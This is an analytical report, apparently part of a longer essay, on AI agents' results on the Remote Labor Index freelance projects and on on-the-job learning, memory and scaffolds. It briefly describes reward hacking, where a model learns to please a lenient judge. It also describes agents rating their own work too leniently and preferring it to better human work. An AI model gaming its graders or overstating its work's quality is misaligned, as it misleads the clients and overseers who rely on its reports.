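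These results suggest that remembering earlier jobs would have helped the agents little in the October 2025 study, where they worked for 240 unrelated clients once each. It could help an agent much more if it made ads for the same restaurant every week, provided someone told it which ads the restaurant rejected.

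## Job know-how that agents did not acquire

If an agent has a note that a restaurant rejected last week's advertisement, the note helps only if the agent can work out what to do differently. People learn how to do this by doing a job many times, and much of what they learn never gets written down. The freelancers behind the Remote Labor Index had, on average, the equivalent of more than a year of full-time practice, while the agents had trained on a lot of text about the same trades but had no practice in them.

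### What the freelancers brought

The 358 professionals whom Mazeika and colleagues recruited on Upwork had, on average, worked 2,341 hours there over 89 jobs and earned $23,364. That is about 26 hours per job, close to the 28.9 hours that the average project in the test took, so a typical freelancer had already finished dozens of jobs of roughly this size.

These averages cover everyone the researchers recruited, including people whose work samples they later dropped. They leave out the people behind about 30 projects that came from elsewhere online. An Upwork record also omits what a person learned at school or in earlier jobs. More importantly, the study did not compare experienced freelancers with beginners on the same project, so the hours can't show how much of the gap between people and agents came from experience.

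Experience matters most when the brief leaves out details. A client who orders a plan of electrical outlets doesn't explain which symbol stands for a socket or that the electrician will need heights as well as positions, because the client is paying someone who already knows. The agents had instructions not to ask questions, so they had to fill such gaps from their training.

In training, an agent has probably processed more manuals and forum advice about architecture than any architect has read, but it has never had a drawing sent back for correction. So an agent that breaks a convention may not know it, or may know it and fail to apply it. Asking the same model about the convention in a separate session would often show which.

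### Artwork the client can edit

Evaluators learned to look for faults such as pixel images delivered when the client had asked for vector artwork. A vector file stores shapes as curves and coordinates, so a designer can enlarge a logo without blurring it, change its colour with one click, or remove the slogan and keep the emblem.

The choice of tool explains this failure better than ignorance of the difference between vector and pixel images. The command-line agents had an image generator, which produces pixels, and their instructions pushed them towards using it. Ignorance is unlikely because any introduction to graphic design covers the difference, and a language model can write SVG, a common vector format, directly as plain text.

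Some mistakes do require know-how to avoid. A program can place a pixel image inside an SVG file, which then has the right extension but still can't be edited. It can also trace the picture automatically and produce thousands of small fragments, all technically vectors, with the lettering broken into pieces. A designer avoids both mistakes by thinking about what the client will do with the file next. An agent that checks only the file extension would miss both problems.

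Adding the sentence "We will change the wording ourselves in a drawing program" to the brief could show whether the agent was able to make a clean file but didn't know the client expected one. If it still delivered fragments, it lacked the skill.

### The engagement ring

The client in the ring project owned an engagement ring with an emerald-cut stone, which is rectangular with the corners cut off. They wanted the same ring with a marquise-cut stone, which is long and narrow with a point at each end. The worker received a photograph and a table of specifications, and had to return an updated 3D model of the ring and realistic pictures of it in rose and yellow gold.

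Replacing the stone also means changing the setting. Prongs, the small metal claws that hold a stone, usually grip an emerald cut at its four trimmed corners. A marquise instead has two points that chip easily, so jewellers commonly cover each with a V-shaped prong.

In 2025 an agent ignored the photograph altogether. The Center for AI Safety found Claude Fable 5's 2026 version of the ring much better than earlier ones, but on closer examination still "unprofessional", with a "low-effort rounded prong design". It said a client would not accept the ring as finished work. The Center doesn't cite a jeweller or explain what the prongs should have looked like. Many real rings have rounded prongs, so it presumably objects to how Fable 5 used them on this stone.

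If the problem was the points of the stone, Fable 5 probably didn't lack the knowledge, because ordinary ring-buying guides recommend V-shaped prongs. It may have kept the prongs from the photograph because the client wanted the same ring, or it may have chosen the easiest shape to build. A simple prong can be made from a cylinder with a rounded end, while a V-shaped one has to follow the outline of the stone.

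A model may also be able to state, when asked, that prongs should protect a marquise's points, but not think of it while working on a band, a stone and two kinds of gold. A jeweller who has had a chipped marquise come back for repair checks the points first, without being asked. Adding the rule to the brief would test this explanation. If the ring improved, the agent could apply the rule but had not recalled it. If the ring stayed the same, that would point to a weakness in 3D modelling.

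### Four ways to acquire know-how

An agent could acquire know-how in four ways, which differ in what changes and for how long.

| Method | What changes | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the weights after release | The model itself | Until later training overwrites it |
| Examples in the context window | Only what the model has in front of it | One session |
| Skill files | Written instructions that the scaffold loads | Until someone edits or deletes them |
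| Training on many occupations before release | The model, for all its users | Until the developer replaces the model |

The agents of October 2025 benefited from the last method to whatever extent their developers had used it. They could also learn from a project's input files, but what they learned lasted only for that project.

### Updating the weights

Updating a model's weights comes closest to what people mean by learning. Someone collects examples of good work, or lets the model attempt jobs and scores the results. A program then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have made the good results more likely, adjusts each one a little in that direction, and repeats the process many times.

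This can work very well for a narrow skill, such as judging the slant of dotted surfaces. The danger is that new training damages old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A model with only two weights, *a* and *b*, is enough to show why:

1. Both weights start at 1. The right answer to an old task is *a* + *b* = 2, and the model gets it right.
2. The right answer to a new task is *a* = 3. Training on the new task alone raises *a* from 1 to 3 and leaves *b* at 1, because *b* has no effect on the new answer.
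3. The model now gets the new task right, but answers the old one with 3 + 1 = 4.

Setting *b* to −1 would have made both answers right, so the model could have had both skills, but no example of the new task moved *b* toward −1. The usual remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones, which requires keeping the old data and paying to train on it again. For a model with billions of weights and thousands of skills, it is also hard to know which old examples to include.

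On Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. The algorithm resets a few little-used parts of a network at a time so they can learn again. It was designed for a different problem, in which networks that train for a very long time lose the ability to learn anything new, so its value against forgetting in a large language model is less clear. Sutton has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn this way.

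Even an agent that forgot nothing would have few successes to learn from. Reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to repeat actions that led to success. The average freelancer had done 89 jobs. An agent that attempted that many at Manus's success rate of 2.5% would succeed at about two, so it would need to learn from its failures.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a technique called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which an AI teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The model sees a failed attempt and feedback on it, works out what it would have done with that feedback, and trains to act that way without the feedback. The evaluators' written reasons for rejecting deliverables would suit this training far better than the verdict alone, because a reason such as "the source file is missing" identifies what the agent needs to change.

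Learning from individual clients is also hard in practice because one model serves many of them at once, and a lesson from one client, such as using feet for dimensions, may be wrong for the next. Developers can train a small separate set of weights for each client, but then they have to test and maintain every set.

### Examples in the context window

A model can also quickly learn a way of working from examples, without any change to its weights. The user places a few finished pieces of work in the context window, and the model takes them into account for every word it produces.

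The results vary widely between models. Two solved examples made GPT-5.2 much better at recognising rotated characters but did not help Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent that invented figures for photographed bills needed only a description of a person's method, so it either lacked the know-how or didn't use it until someone spelled it out.

Dwarkesh Patel described a similar experience in a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, his podcast about AI. When he wrote an essay with a model, the model's first four paragraphs were bad. After he rewrote them and showed it the new versions, it made good suggestions for the next paragraph. By the next session, it had lost what it had learned about his preferences.

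Examples seem to help models less when a task depends on taste. Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than at picking up patterns from examples. Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5.1 to design a graphic and gave it many examples of the group's style. According to Hong and colleagues, it produced a graph cluttered with too much information, while one of the group's designers, given the same task, produced a clean and simple chart. Fable 5.1 apparently did not infer from the examples how much to leave out.

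A context window of one million tokens could hold written notes on a whole career, but probably few of its images. Divided among 89 past jobs, it leaves about 11,000 tokens for each, enough for several thousand words. But GPT-6 Astra receives a single scanned floor plan as 8,580 patches, and if each patch takes up as much space as one token, the scan fills about three quarters of its job's share. For visual work, then, someone has to choose which few examples to show, and choosing well already takes some know-how.

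### Skill files

A skill file is a set of written instructions for one kind of task, which the scaffold loads when the task comes up. It can include domain knowledge and small programs as well as a list of steps. People write many of these files, but some agents now write their own. The Batch describes how Hermes Agent does it:

1. The agent works on a problem for a long time, or fixes an error.
2. It decides that it has completed the task successfully.
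3. It writes a skill file about how it did the task.
4. A background program archives files that go unused for more than 90 days, and a language model decides whether to keep, merge or archive the others.

The second step is the weakest for freelance work, because an agent that judges its own projects too leniently will base skill files on work that a client would reject. Merging the files later would tidy them but not correct their mistakes.

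Files written by people avoid that problem. *Our Bitter Lesson About Work* (Zinner, 2026) describes a skill file for slides that began with the company's template, its brand book and a "golden copy" of a presentation Zinner liked. Over the year, Zinner wrote recurring corrections down as instructions and tested them until the agent got the slides right. Some of the instructions reflected personal taste, and others what colleagues expect from a clear update. Zinner reports that the method worked, but this is one user's experience without a measured comparison.

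The skill file's advantage may also be temporary. By November 2026, Zinner's colleagues were sending around noticeably better presentations too, with clean layouts and readable text, and as far as Zinner knew, none of them had anything like the skill file. If so, newer models had picked up the general skill of laying out a readable slide without anyone at the company teaching them. They would still need to see the company's own template to follow it.

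Patel doubts that written instructions can replace practice at all. In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, he compares prompting a model to teaching the saxophone through written notes. Nobody learns to play this way, however good the notes become. The teacher sends each student away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without ever having touched the instrument.

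The comparison works well for skills that depend on fine adjustment, but less well for conventions. For example, "Deliver the logo as editable curves, with the text on its own layer" is a complete instruction, and an agent that can draw curves needs no practice to follow it. The abandoned checklists in the RLI study are better evidence for Patel's view, since anyone writing a skill file for design would have the same difficulty putting professional standards into words.

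### Training before release

Developers can also try to teach a model the know-how of many occupations in advance. They collect tasks from accountants, designers or lawyers, have the model attempt them repeatedly, and reward good results. Every user of the trained model then benefits from that practice at once.

In May 2025, Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, argued on Patel's podcast that even if AI progress stalled completely, we should expect this method to automate white-collar tasks within five years, because collecting data on them is so easy and so valuable. Patel replied that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear in that case, because models would do many tasks tolerably well but still be unable to build up context as employees do.

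By December 2025 Patel had raised a second objection, in an essay that Grilo (2026) reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Developers were working hard to build skills into their models one by one. If they were close to a system that learns like a person, Patel argued, this approach would be "doomed", since such a system could pick up the skills by itself. This is a fair point about what developers expect, but it doesn't show that the approach fails, because a developer might reasonably train for specific skills now and switch when a better method is available.

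Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* argues that models have improved mainly through more and better data, and that it isn't clear whether they have become much better at learning from a given amount of it. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, also compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) reports that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) than better designs did. The data improved mostly through better filtering and better synthetic examples, which machine-learning researchers can produce without expertise in any other trade.

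That is encouraging for trades with plenty of public material and clear tests of success, but less so for jewellery. A program can check whether code runs, while someone with taste has to judge whether a prong looks right. If a developer rewards a model based on a lenient judge's ratings, the model will learn to please that judge.

### The dispute over on-the-job learning

Hendrycks told WIRED in 2025 that agents cannot pick up skills on the job as people do. Patel had made the same argument in a Dwarkesh Podcast essay that June, after spending more than a hundred hours trying to build small tools for the podcast. Patel rated the models about five out of ten at jobs such as cleaning up transcripts and finding clips, and they did not improve. People are useful, Patel argued, mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise. Patel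 gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar work.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in a reply to the essay. Greenblatt thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing whether something went well and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. On this view, AI learns in roughly the same way as people but less well, because models are poor at telling whether they have succeeded and learn less from each experience. Greenblatt thinks both weaknesses are shrinking, and guessed that some fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning would be enough for Patel's transcripts.

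Greenblatt also argued that, for most useful tasks, something other than the inability to learn on the job holds agents back. In software engineering at the time, agents could not match people who had three hours for a task, usually because they got confused or acted badly as agents. A person with three hours has little time to learn on the job either, and the same reasoning applies to a freelance project such as a single floor plan.

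One of the writers of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, also replied. This writer gave even odds of continual learning by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel's estimate, because they expected AI to be speeding up AI research by then. Continual learning might begin crudely, with developers adding a round of training on real work every week and later every day.

An AI system that did learn on the job would have a great advantage over people, because its copies could pool what they learned. Patel expected diminishing returns even from this pooling. In a passage that a commenter quotes on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he supposes that the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal from their work and the next thousand less, and asks whether the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed.

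In November 2026, Patel announced a change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Patel now expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The main reason is how fast AI advanced in mathematics, where a computer or an expert can check the result. AI research has many such checks too, so Patel expects AI to speed it up dramatically.

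Eleven days later, in reply to objections, Patel still maintained that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. Patel said that GPT-6 "can't be my video editor" and that it is totally wrong to call such a system able to automate all white-collar work. But Patel now expects the limitation to end sooner, and thinks that AI which is narrowly excellent at AI research will soon produce systems that are capable in the general way people are. The *AI 2027* writer had argued something close to this in reply to the original essay.

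The new forecast depends on AI making real discoveries about learning, and the evidence on this from autumn 2026 is mixed. Owen and Bye tested whether agents could invent a training technique as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, which the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of its gains, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This was an early result on a single technique, and models are improving quickly, but the forecast depends on this kind of research succeeding.

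I think much of the dispute depends on where the know-how for a job exists before the job begins. The conventions for vector artwork and marquise settings are public, so broad training can supply them. A company's house style is private, but its past work documents it, so examples or a skill file can supply at least part of it. What a particular client finds funny in a video may not exist in any document until the client reacts to a draft. Earlier training can't supply that, but a few rounds of feedback in a long context window might.

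The RLI projects mostly need the first kind of know-how, and their input files supply enough of the second. As with memory between projects, Hendrycks and Patel may well be right about employment even if on-the-job learning explains little about these 240 projects. Automation rates on them rose sharply in 2026, even though the models still did not learn from one project to the next.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

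An employer's own tasks need more private know-how, and Epoch AI has tested models on such tasks. In February 2026 one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to automate parts of the job, but AI failed every task. The group then built a larger test. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders applied the standard Epoch AI sets for its own staff.

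Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that round, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues warn that this does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the work, because they may have met the easier requirements, and a manager would have rejected or returned every piece. The researchers had also removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. A test that drops tasks once models can do them will tend to show models failing at all the remaining tasks.

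The next round, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* dates to November 17, included newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, again tested six models, and none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%, although the two score about the same on the group's index of general benchmarks. Models of similar general ability can therefore differ considerably in how well they do a particular organisation's work.

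Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre. A good contractor has the skills of the trade but doesn't know how a particular employer likes things done. If that is the difference between Epoch AI's two standards, the models had the public know-how for the task but lacked the private kind. The models' work may also have fallen short simply because it wasn't good enough.

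In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, which an employee might avoid by knowing what colleagues have already tried. They also relied on their first attempts. That looks more like a working habit than a gap in knowledge, so a scaffold could require a second draft. They struggled to pick out the key findings. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people.

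That preference matters most for learning on the job. A junior designer improves by comparing a draft with a senior colleague's version and seeing why the other one is better. An agent that prefers its own draft in the same comparison sees nothing to correct. If it then writes a skill file, it will record its own habits as the house style.

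## What changed when newer agents tried the same projects

None of the agents in the October 2025 study learned on the job, yet newer agents have done far better on the same 240 projects. Manus completed six of them in 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 completed about 99 in November 2026. Between those tests, researchers changed the models, the software around them, the time limit and the budget. The proposed causes of the 2025 failures imply that different changes should have helped.

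### The conditions in 2025

The 2025 agents could not ask the client questions, and those with computer use had an hour per session by default. Manus produced most of its deliverables in June 2025, four months before the study appeared. Mazeika and colleagues also tried Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, a model that can click and type, but it struggled because Google had tuned it only for web browsers.

No agent reached the cap of $30 per project, and the average cost was $2.34. Raising the cap alone would have changed little, because the agents stopped when they considered the job finished or when the session ended.

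The 8-second video was probably that short because the video generator Veo 3 makes 8-second clips, although Mazeika and colleagues don't identify the agent or how it made the video. The agent would have needed sixty clips to fill the eight minutes the client wanted. If the $30 cap covered the generator's fees, the agent could spend only 50 cents on each clip, less than Google charged at the time. So it could hardly have generated the whole video this way, but it could have drawn an animation with a program, which has no fee per second, or repeated and extended its material.

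### GPT-5 with and without a mouse

GPT-5, the only model the researchers tested in two setups, had an automation rate of 1.7% through the command line and 0.8% with computer use. It completed only four projects, worth a total of $1,180, in the first setup and two, worth a total of $858, in the second.

The command-line setup succeeded on four projects and the computer-use setup on two. If those were six different projects, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven 69% of the time. If the command-line setup also succeeded on both of the computer-use setup's projects, the results differed on only two projects, and chance alone would favor the same setup on both half the time.

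The two setups also differed in their other tools. The paper's appendix lists image, speech and video generators for the command-line setup, while the computer-use setup has only mouse and keyboard control, a file editor and a command line. (Scale AI's leaderboard page implies that every agent had the generators.) Advertisements and logos, which need an image generator, were among the few jobs that agents did well in 2025. Failing two advertisement projects for lack of a generator could account for the whole difference in results, even if the mouse helped on other projects.

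### The conditions in July 2026

For its 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety stopped building its own scaffolds and ran each model in its developer's commercial coding software. Anthropic's models ran in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex CLI, both command-line agents to which the researchers added computer use.

| | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time per project | One hour by default with computer use | Up to 24 hours |
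| Spending cap per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Claude Fable 5 |
| Installed software | Little that suited the projects | More than 30 professional programs |
| Graphics processor | Not part of the described setup | One Nvidia A100 when a task needs it |
| Review before delivery | By the agent itself, if at all | By a second agent |

The programs cover all the main kinds of work in the index, and include Blender and FreeCAD for 3D models, Inkscape for vector artwork, Kdenlive for video, Audacity for sound and MuseScore for sheet music. The graphics processor speeds up rendering and video encoding, so an agent that finds a badly placed sink now has time to move it and render the bathroom again.

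The caps differ because Fable 5 costs more per token. The Center for AI Safety set them high enough that agents would rarely reach them, and it has not yet studied how results change with spending. In 2025, agents left most of their budget unused, but the new worker-critic loop encourages them to keep spending.

These budgets also bring an agent's cost closer to a person's. Half the projects with known prices had cost the client $200 or less. An agent that spends its full $150 on a small logo job may cost more than the freelancer did, yet the result still counts as a success in the automation rate.

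### The scores after October 2025

Progress was slow at first. On Scale AI's leaderboard, the original Manus and Manus 1.5 each completed six projects, and Manus 1.6 Max completed seven. GPT-5.2 completed five or six, depending on its reasoning setting. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 4.17% in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. The large gains came with the new conditions in July 2026 and again in November.

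| Model | Scaffold | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not listed | 1.25% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Not listed | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Cowork | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex CLI | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Not listed | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not listed | 20.8% | 50 |
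| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not listed | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Not listed | 41.3% | 99 |

Newer models did not always do better. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, Gemini 3 Pro completed only one more project than Gemini 2.5 Pro and scored below several older systems.

Many reports from July 2026, including Clark's *Import AI 464*, give 16.1% for Fable 5 instead of 15.8%. According to The Decoder, evaluators had judged only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. Fable 5 had succeeded on 35 of the 218, or 16.1%, and its rate would have been 14.6% if it had failed every missing project. *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, adds that the 22 missing projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty. Anthropic later restored access. The final 15.8% corresponds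 to 38 successes out of 240, so Fable 5 apparently succeeded on three of the last 22, close to its rate on the others.

The November figures come from a table that Anthropic published with Fable 5.2. All four correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 240, which suggests that the models attempted the full set. The table predates OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. It doesn't list the scaffolds, time limits or budgets for these tests, and refers readers to the model's system card for the methods. Fable 5.2 ran at "high" effort, a setting below its maximum, while the other three models ran at their highest, so a more generous effort setting can't explain Fable 5.2's lead.

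Sampling error can't explain Fable 5.2's lead over Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 either. With 240 projects, the margin of error is about six percentage points for Fable 5.2 and about five for the other three, so their order is uncertain.

The rise is real even if newer models had already trained on some of the test projects. Scale AI warns of this risk for the ten public projects; the other 230 are private. Even if Fable 5.2 completed all ten public projects because of such training, it also completed at least 89 of the private ones, or 38.7%. Any explanation of the 2025 failures therefore has to be compatible with the rise.

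### The tree-care advertisement

One project shows progress that the automation rate doesn't capture. Skyline Tree Services wanted an animated advertisement, about 60 seconds long, explaining trimming, pruning, stump removal and tree health. The brief asked for flat 2D drawings in natural colours, with bold lettering, icons, some character movement and smooth transitions. The only input file was a recording of the narrator.

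The worker first has to find out what the narrator says and when, then plan a scene for each passage, draw and animate it, and fit the pictures to the recording. At the end, someone has to watch the whole video with the sound on.

In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro tried this project and failed. Mazeika and colleagues give its video as an example of unacceptable work but don't include the evaluators' reasons. The client supplied no pictures, so Gemini cannot have failed by misreading them. The brief also left the look of the advertisement fairly open, much as the briefs for the Halloween advertisements did, and an image generator could probably have produced a decent picture of a man pruning a tree.

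The hard part is making a minute of coherent animation. With Veo 3, an agent would have needed at least eight clips, and the tree surgeon might have looked different in each one. The agent would also have had to cut the clips so that the stump appeared when the narrator mentioned it. If the agent had drawn the animation with a program instead, it could have kept the tree surgeon consistent, but it would have had to build him out of simple shapes. Childlike drawings made this way were a common fault in 2025.

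GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 made the same advertisement in 2026. The Center for AI Safety compares frames from the introduction, the consultation and the safety scene, and reports that the newer models' pictures are noticeably better. The movement is smoother and fits the narration better. But the Center says a client would not accept Fable 5's version as finished work, so the project counts as a failure in the automation rate in both years.

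Several changes could have produced the improvement. Flat shapes are easy to describe in code, so a model that programs better can also animate better. A speech recognition program can list the time of every word, so an agent can match pictures to the narration without judging the timing by ear. The 2026 agents also had video-editing software and a day to work.

Checking the result remains hard. A 60-second video at 24 frames per second has 1,440 frames, and an agent that looks at one frame per second sees 60 of them. That is enough to notice a missing scene or an ugly drawing, but it may not be enough to notice a character's arm jerking between two frames. A worker and a critic that both rely on screenshots could therefore approve an advertisement with a flaw that any viewer would see immediately.

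### Model or scaffold

Gemini 2.5 Pro tried the advertisement only under the 2025 conditions, and Fable 5 tried it only with the 2026 software and time limit. Across the whole index, the published results also differ in both model and setup, so the rise combines the effects of both.

Subtracting one effect from the other may not even be possible, because a better setup can be worth more to a better model. Suppose researchers tested one old and one new model in both setups and got these results, which are invented for illustration apart from the six and the 38:

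| | 2025 setup | 2026 setup |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 6 projects | 10 projects |
| New model | 12 projects | 38 projects |

In this example, switching only the model adds six completed projects, and switching only the setup adds four. Switching both adds 32. Of those, 22 need both changes, perhaps because only the new model can operate Blender and only the new setup has it installed. Someone who tested the new setup only with the old model would conclude that the software hardly mattered.

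To measure the separate effects of the model and the setup, researchers would have to run GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the July 2026 setup, and Fable 5 with the 2025 software and its limits of one hour and $30. They could then remove one improvement at a time, such as the critic or the graphics processor. With spending capped at $50 per project, each additional run of all 240 projects would cost at most $12,000. Judging each run would take people about 90 to 140 hours, assuming two or three evaluations per project at the 2025 average of 11.4 minutes each. A research group could afford this, but the developers would have to still offer the old models.

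Until someone does this, comparisons between models in the same setup are the best evidence. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both ran in Claude Code in July 2026, with the same software, time limit and kind of critic. Fable 5 completed 38 projects and Opus 4.8 completed 20. If the models were equally good, a gap this large would occur only about one time in forty, even if they had succeeded on entirely different projects. Fable 5's spending cap was three times as high, but its tokens cost more, and the Center for AI Safety set both caps so that agents would rarely reach them. Most of the difference in completed projects is therefore probably due to the model.

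The November results suggest the same on a larger scale. Fable 5.2 completed 56 more projects than Fable 5.1. If Anthropic tested both with the same setup, which would be the natural way to compare its own models, changing the model alone more than doubled the completion rate. A fixed budget would have helped Fable 5.2 a little, since its tokens cost 20% less and the same money buys 25% more of them, but that difference is far too small to explain the result by itself.

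There is less evidence on how much the setup contributed. The Center for AI Safety found that the critic helped, and Opus 4.8 completed twice as many projects as Opus 4.6 after the conditions changed, but the model had changed too. The setup may also have mattered mostly by removing obstacles, since no model can finish a render that takes three hours in a one-hour session.

### Better vision or better production

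If weak vision caused many of the original failures, agents with better vision should complete more projects. The Center for AI Safety reports that in the apartment project, newer models produced visibly more accurate floor plans and more detailed 3D models. An accurate plan has to reproduce the walls in the client's scan, so the newer agents did this step better. They may have perceived the scan better, or they may have used a program to enlarge and measure it.

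Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists vision among the areas in which the new model improved, along with coding and reasoning. The company's product page has scores for the same four models on several other tests, which makes it possible to check whether automation rates follow vision:

| Model | Automation rate | Reading charts (Chartography) | Computer use (OSWorld 2.1) | Robot control (RoboDojo) |
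|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 73.4% | 89.3% | 64.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 64.4% | 87.2% | 39.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 71.0% | 79.5% | 29.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 44.8% | 83.5% | 27.6% |

Automation rates don't follow the ability to read charts. GPT-6 Astra reads charts almost as well as Fable 5.2 but completed half as many projects. Opus 5.5 is nearly 20 points better at charts than Fable 5.1, but its automation rate is only 3.4 points higher.

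Robot control scores follow the automation rate more closely. In RoboDojo, a model controls a simulated two-armed robot using camera images, so it has to judge positions in space, move, look again and correct itself. A designer who fits a 3D model to photographs does something similar. Fable 5.2 is far ahead on both RoboDojo and the automation rate, and the other three models are in the same order on both. However, two more tests in Anthropic's table, one of coding and one of business workflows, also put the four models in this order, though with a much smaller lead for Fable 5.2. With so few models and so many tests, some agreement is bound to be coincidence. At most, the results suggest that spatial skill and self-correction are better candidates for explaining the automation rate than the ability to read an image once.

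The advantage of Fable 5.2 also seems to depend on the kind of work. It succeeded nearly twice as often as Opus 5.5 on the freelance projects, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, calls its gain on the Remote Labor Index "large and important". But Mowshowitz also notes that Opus 5.5 keeps an edge on some tests in which a judge rates the finished work. On one of these, a test of knowledge work called AA-Briefcase, Opus 5.5 has an Elo score of 1,800 and Fable 5.2 has 1,785, so judges would prefer Fable 5.2's work about 48% of the time.

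A likely reason is that the index contains so much 3D work, animation and architecture. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as its best model for 3D, hardware and motion design, and says it can use code to create animations and educational videos with sound. This would fit Graham Neubig's view that agents struggle with visual work partly because they write code where a designer would use visual software. Developers may have reduced this problem by making models better at drawing in code, without teaching them to work like designers. Anthropic's table gives only the total, so it doesn't show whether the extra successes are in 3D and animation.

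### Better tools and better checking

GPT-5.5 completed only 6.3% of the projects, even with a day of working time, suitable programs and a critic that opened the folder of deliverables. These conditions directly address missing and corrupted files, the only recorded faults in many of the 2025 deliverables. Failures caused by missing software or short sessions should therefore have been the easiest to remove.

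Either GPT-5.5 still left out many files, or its complete deliverables were not good enough. The published examples suggest the second. For instance, its bathroom project included a 3D model, but the model was malformed. Evaluators in 2025 could stop at the first critical flaw, so better conditions may have removed the recorded fault and exposed the next one. Counting the four kinds of fault in the 2026 deliverables would test this, but the Center for AI Safety's July report does not include such a count.

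Installing a program also doesn't mean an agent can use it well. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes results from OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 computer tasks that typically take a person more than an hour and a half. The best agent, which used Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of them and earned 54.8% of the available partial credit. Agents particularly struggled to keep track of many items or adapt to changing requirements. Clark expected rapid progress, because scores on the first version of the test had risen from about 30% to about 75% in a year.

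By November, Opus 5.5 earned 87.2% of the partial credit on part of OSWorld 2.1, a revised version of the benchmark. The two versions are not strictly comparable, but agents evidently became much better at operating software in those months. This may have helped them do better on the freelance projects. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Opus 5.5 completed 48 fewer projects than Fable 5.2 despite scoring only about two points lower in computer use.

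Checking probably improved as well. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 questions and verifies its own work and flags results it cannot reproduce, but this description mostly concerns engineering and research, where the model can run a test. If it also checks its visual work more carefully, the same critic in the same scaffold should find less to correct in its first drafts than in Fable 5.1's. Session records would show how often the critic sent work back.

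### No memory from one project to the next

As the Center for AI Safety describes it, the July 2026 setup did not carry notes, files or feedback, including evaluators' verdicts, from one project to the next. So Fable 5 started each project without experience of the others, as Manus had, and completed six times as many projects.

Automation rates rose to 15.8% in July, in a setup that did not let agents learn from earlier projects. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a lack of long-term memory kept the 2025 agents near zero. If the lack of continual learning had been the main obstacle, rates should have stayed low until the breakthrough that Khoja and Hiscott thought continual learning would need. Anthropic does not list memory among the conditions of its November tests either, and it probably would have mentioned it if Fable 5.2 had learned from project to project.

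Lack of memory could still explain some of the remaining failures. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, failing about 141 projects, and it might have completed a few of those if it could remember what earlier clients had sent back, as a designer can. The higher scores don't show whether it would have, because the gains came from projects that agents learned to complete without such a memory.

Memory within a project may have mattered more in 2026 than in 2025. An agent that works for up to 24 hours and revises its files after every review has much more to keep track of than one that stops within the hour. Newer models also seem to make better use of their notes. In the card game *Slay the Spire*, access to saved notes improved Fable 5's results three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. But no published run of the index compares agents with and without notes.

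Job know-how is the hardest cause to assess from the scores. The newer agents may know more about what clients expect, apply the same knowledge better, or just draw better. Fable 5's ring, which was improved but still unprofessional, is consistent with all three. The results do show that agents don't need to practise on the job to gain the know-how that most of the 99 projects required. Hong's results at Epoch AI suggest that this isn't true of work that depends on one employer's habits.

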